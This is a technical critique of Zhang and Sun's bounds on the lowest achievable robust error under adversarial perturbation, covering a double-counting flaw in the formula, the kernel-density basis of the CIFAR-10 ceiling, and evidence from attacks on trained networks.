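The formula thus gives an irreducible error of 31.6%, which would limit robust accuracy to 68.4%, but the classifier with its threshold at 0 has a robust accuracy of 69.1%. With the original distribution, the formula gives exactly the robust error of the Bayes classifier.

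The smoothed version is wrong because it counts the perturbation twice. An attacker can't cause an error on an input of class +1 at 0.8, since the largest allowed perturbation moves it to 0.3, still on the correct side of the cut. But smoothing may move the input to 0.4, and the formula then counts it as an error because it is within 0.5 of the cut.

The difference is under one percentage point here, but it can be much larger. Suppose half the inputs are at 0 with label −1, half are at 1 with label +1, and ε = 0.4. A threshold at 0.5 makes no errors under attack. Smoothing spreads the two classes over the intervals from −0.4 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4, and the second smoothing makes K the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. A quarter of each smoothed class lies in K, so the formula gives an irreducible error of 25%, although the true value is 0%.

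The mistake is in the proof that robust training fits D′. An input counts as a success only if the classifier is right at every point of the ball. Zhang and Sun express this correctly by taking the fraction of the ball that the classifier labels correctly and rounding it down to 0 or 1. They then treat the expression as an ordinary average over the ball, which would be correct only without the rounding.

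The argument still shows that the Bayes error of D′ is a valid lower bound on the robust error of any classifier. Accuracy on D′ is accuracy under random perturbations, and a deliberate attacker does at least as much damage. In the example on the line, the bound is 16.8%, far below the lowest achievable robust error of 30.9%.

A follow-up paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), restates the upper bound on robustness, again starting from the Bayes error of D′ and adding a term for the region near the boundary.

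### The ceiling for CIFAR-10

Double counting can't be the main source of the 32.5% error that Zhang and Sun report for CIFAR-10. The closest training images from different classes are 27 times the perturbation radius of 2/255 apart, so the formula would give an error of practically zero if it used the training images themselves as the distribution.

The overlap between classes must come from Zhang and Sun's density estimate. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around every training image and adds up the bumps. Wider bumps make the classes overlap more, so the ceiling on robustness depends on the bump width, which the data do not determine well in 3,072 dimensions. Pydi and Jog did the same kind of smoothing by adding noise.

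Zhang and Sun point out that the irreducible robust error of CIFAR-10 is more than six times its Bayes error, and suggest that requiring robustness creates the additional uncertainty. But the Bayes error in that comparison comes from human votes and the robust error from kernel densities, so some of the increase, possibly most of it, could come from the change of method. A fair comparison would also estimate the Bayes error from kernel densities, by setting the radius to zero.

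Attacks on trained networks are also evidence against the ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A network that withstands every change up to 8/255 also withstands every change up to 2/255, so its measured accuracy at the smaller radius must be at least as high. This is not a proof, because attacks can miss failures, but for the ceiling to hold, AutoAttack would have to miss failures at 2/255 on at least 6% of test images. A certified accuracy above 67.49% at 2/255 would refute the ceiling.

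Zhang and Sun checked their ceilings against networks produced by certified training, and every network stayed below its ceiling. On Moons, for example, the network reached 84.2% against a ceiling of 85.7%. This test is weak because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy and the networks may not be the best possible, so a ceiling that is slightly too low could still pass.

They also compute a stricter version, which requires the classifier to match the label of every example that could occur inside the ball. No classifier can do this where labels are random, because the same input can have either label. On the line, every input has some chance of either label, so the strict robust accuracy is 0% for every classifier, even without an attack. On Moons, the measured value fell from 84.2% to less than 0.00001%. Zhang and Sun take such drops as a reason to rethink the definition.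 Using the Bayes label of the altered input would avoid the problem, because that label stays the same however many examples are drawn.

### Why the estimates disagree

The results for CIFAR-10 do not follow the strength of the attack:

| What replaces the true distribution | Attack | Estimated lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| The training images themselves | L∞, 8/255 | practically 0% |
| Human votes on each image | none | about 5% |
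| Training images with heavy noise | L2, 3 | at least 25% |
| Kernel densities around the images | L∞, 2/255 | 32.5% |

The estimates depend on how much overlap each method puts between the classes. A finite set of images has almost none, because hardly any image occurs twice. In an appendix, Zhang and Sun prove that the Bayes error is zero whenever no input appears with two different labels, and conclude that one has to define the distribution before calculating anything from it. Noise and kernels create overlap, but the data don't determine the right amount. For example, estimating the densities on the line with kernels of standard deviation 1 would give bell curves with a variance of 2 instead of 1, and would raise the estimate of the lowest robust error at ε = 0.5 from 30.9% to 36.2%.

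The researchers also have different populations of images in mind. Yang and colleagues accept that some dogs look like cats but observe that such pictures rarely appear in standard datasets, which are well curated. Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph always loses information, so some uncertainty about the label is unavoidable. Both can be right, since Zhang and Sun are describing photographs in general rather than benchmarks. A classifier could be nearly perfect on a curated dataset even if the Bayes error is substantial on the pictures that the curators left out.

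Trained classifiers give an upper bound on the lowest possible robust error, because it can't exceed the error of any existing classifier. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of 62.84% at 2/255 means the lowest robust error is at most about 37%. At 8/255 it is at most about 26%, if AutoAttack found nearly all the failures of the best network. The matching calculations give a lower bound of zero in both cases, so the true value at 8/255 could be anywhere from 0% to about 26%.
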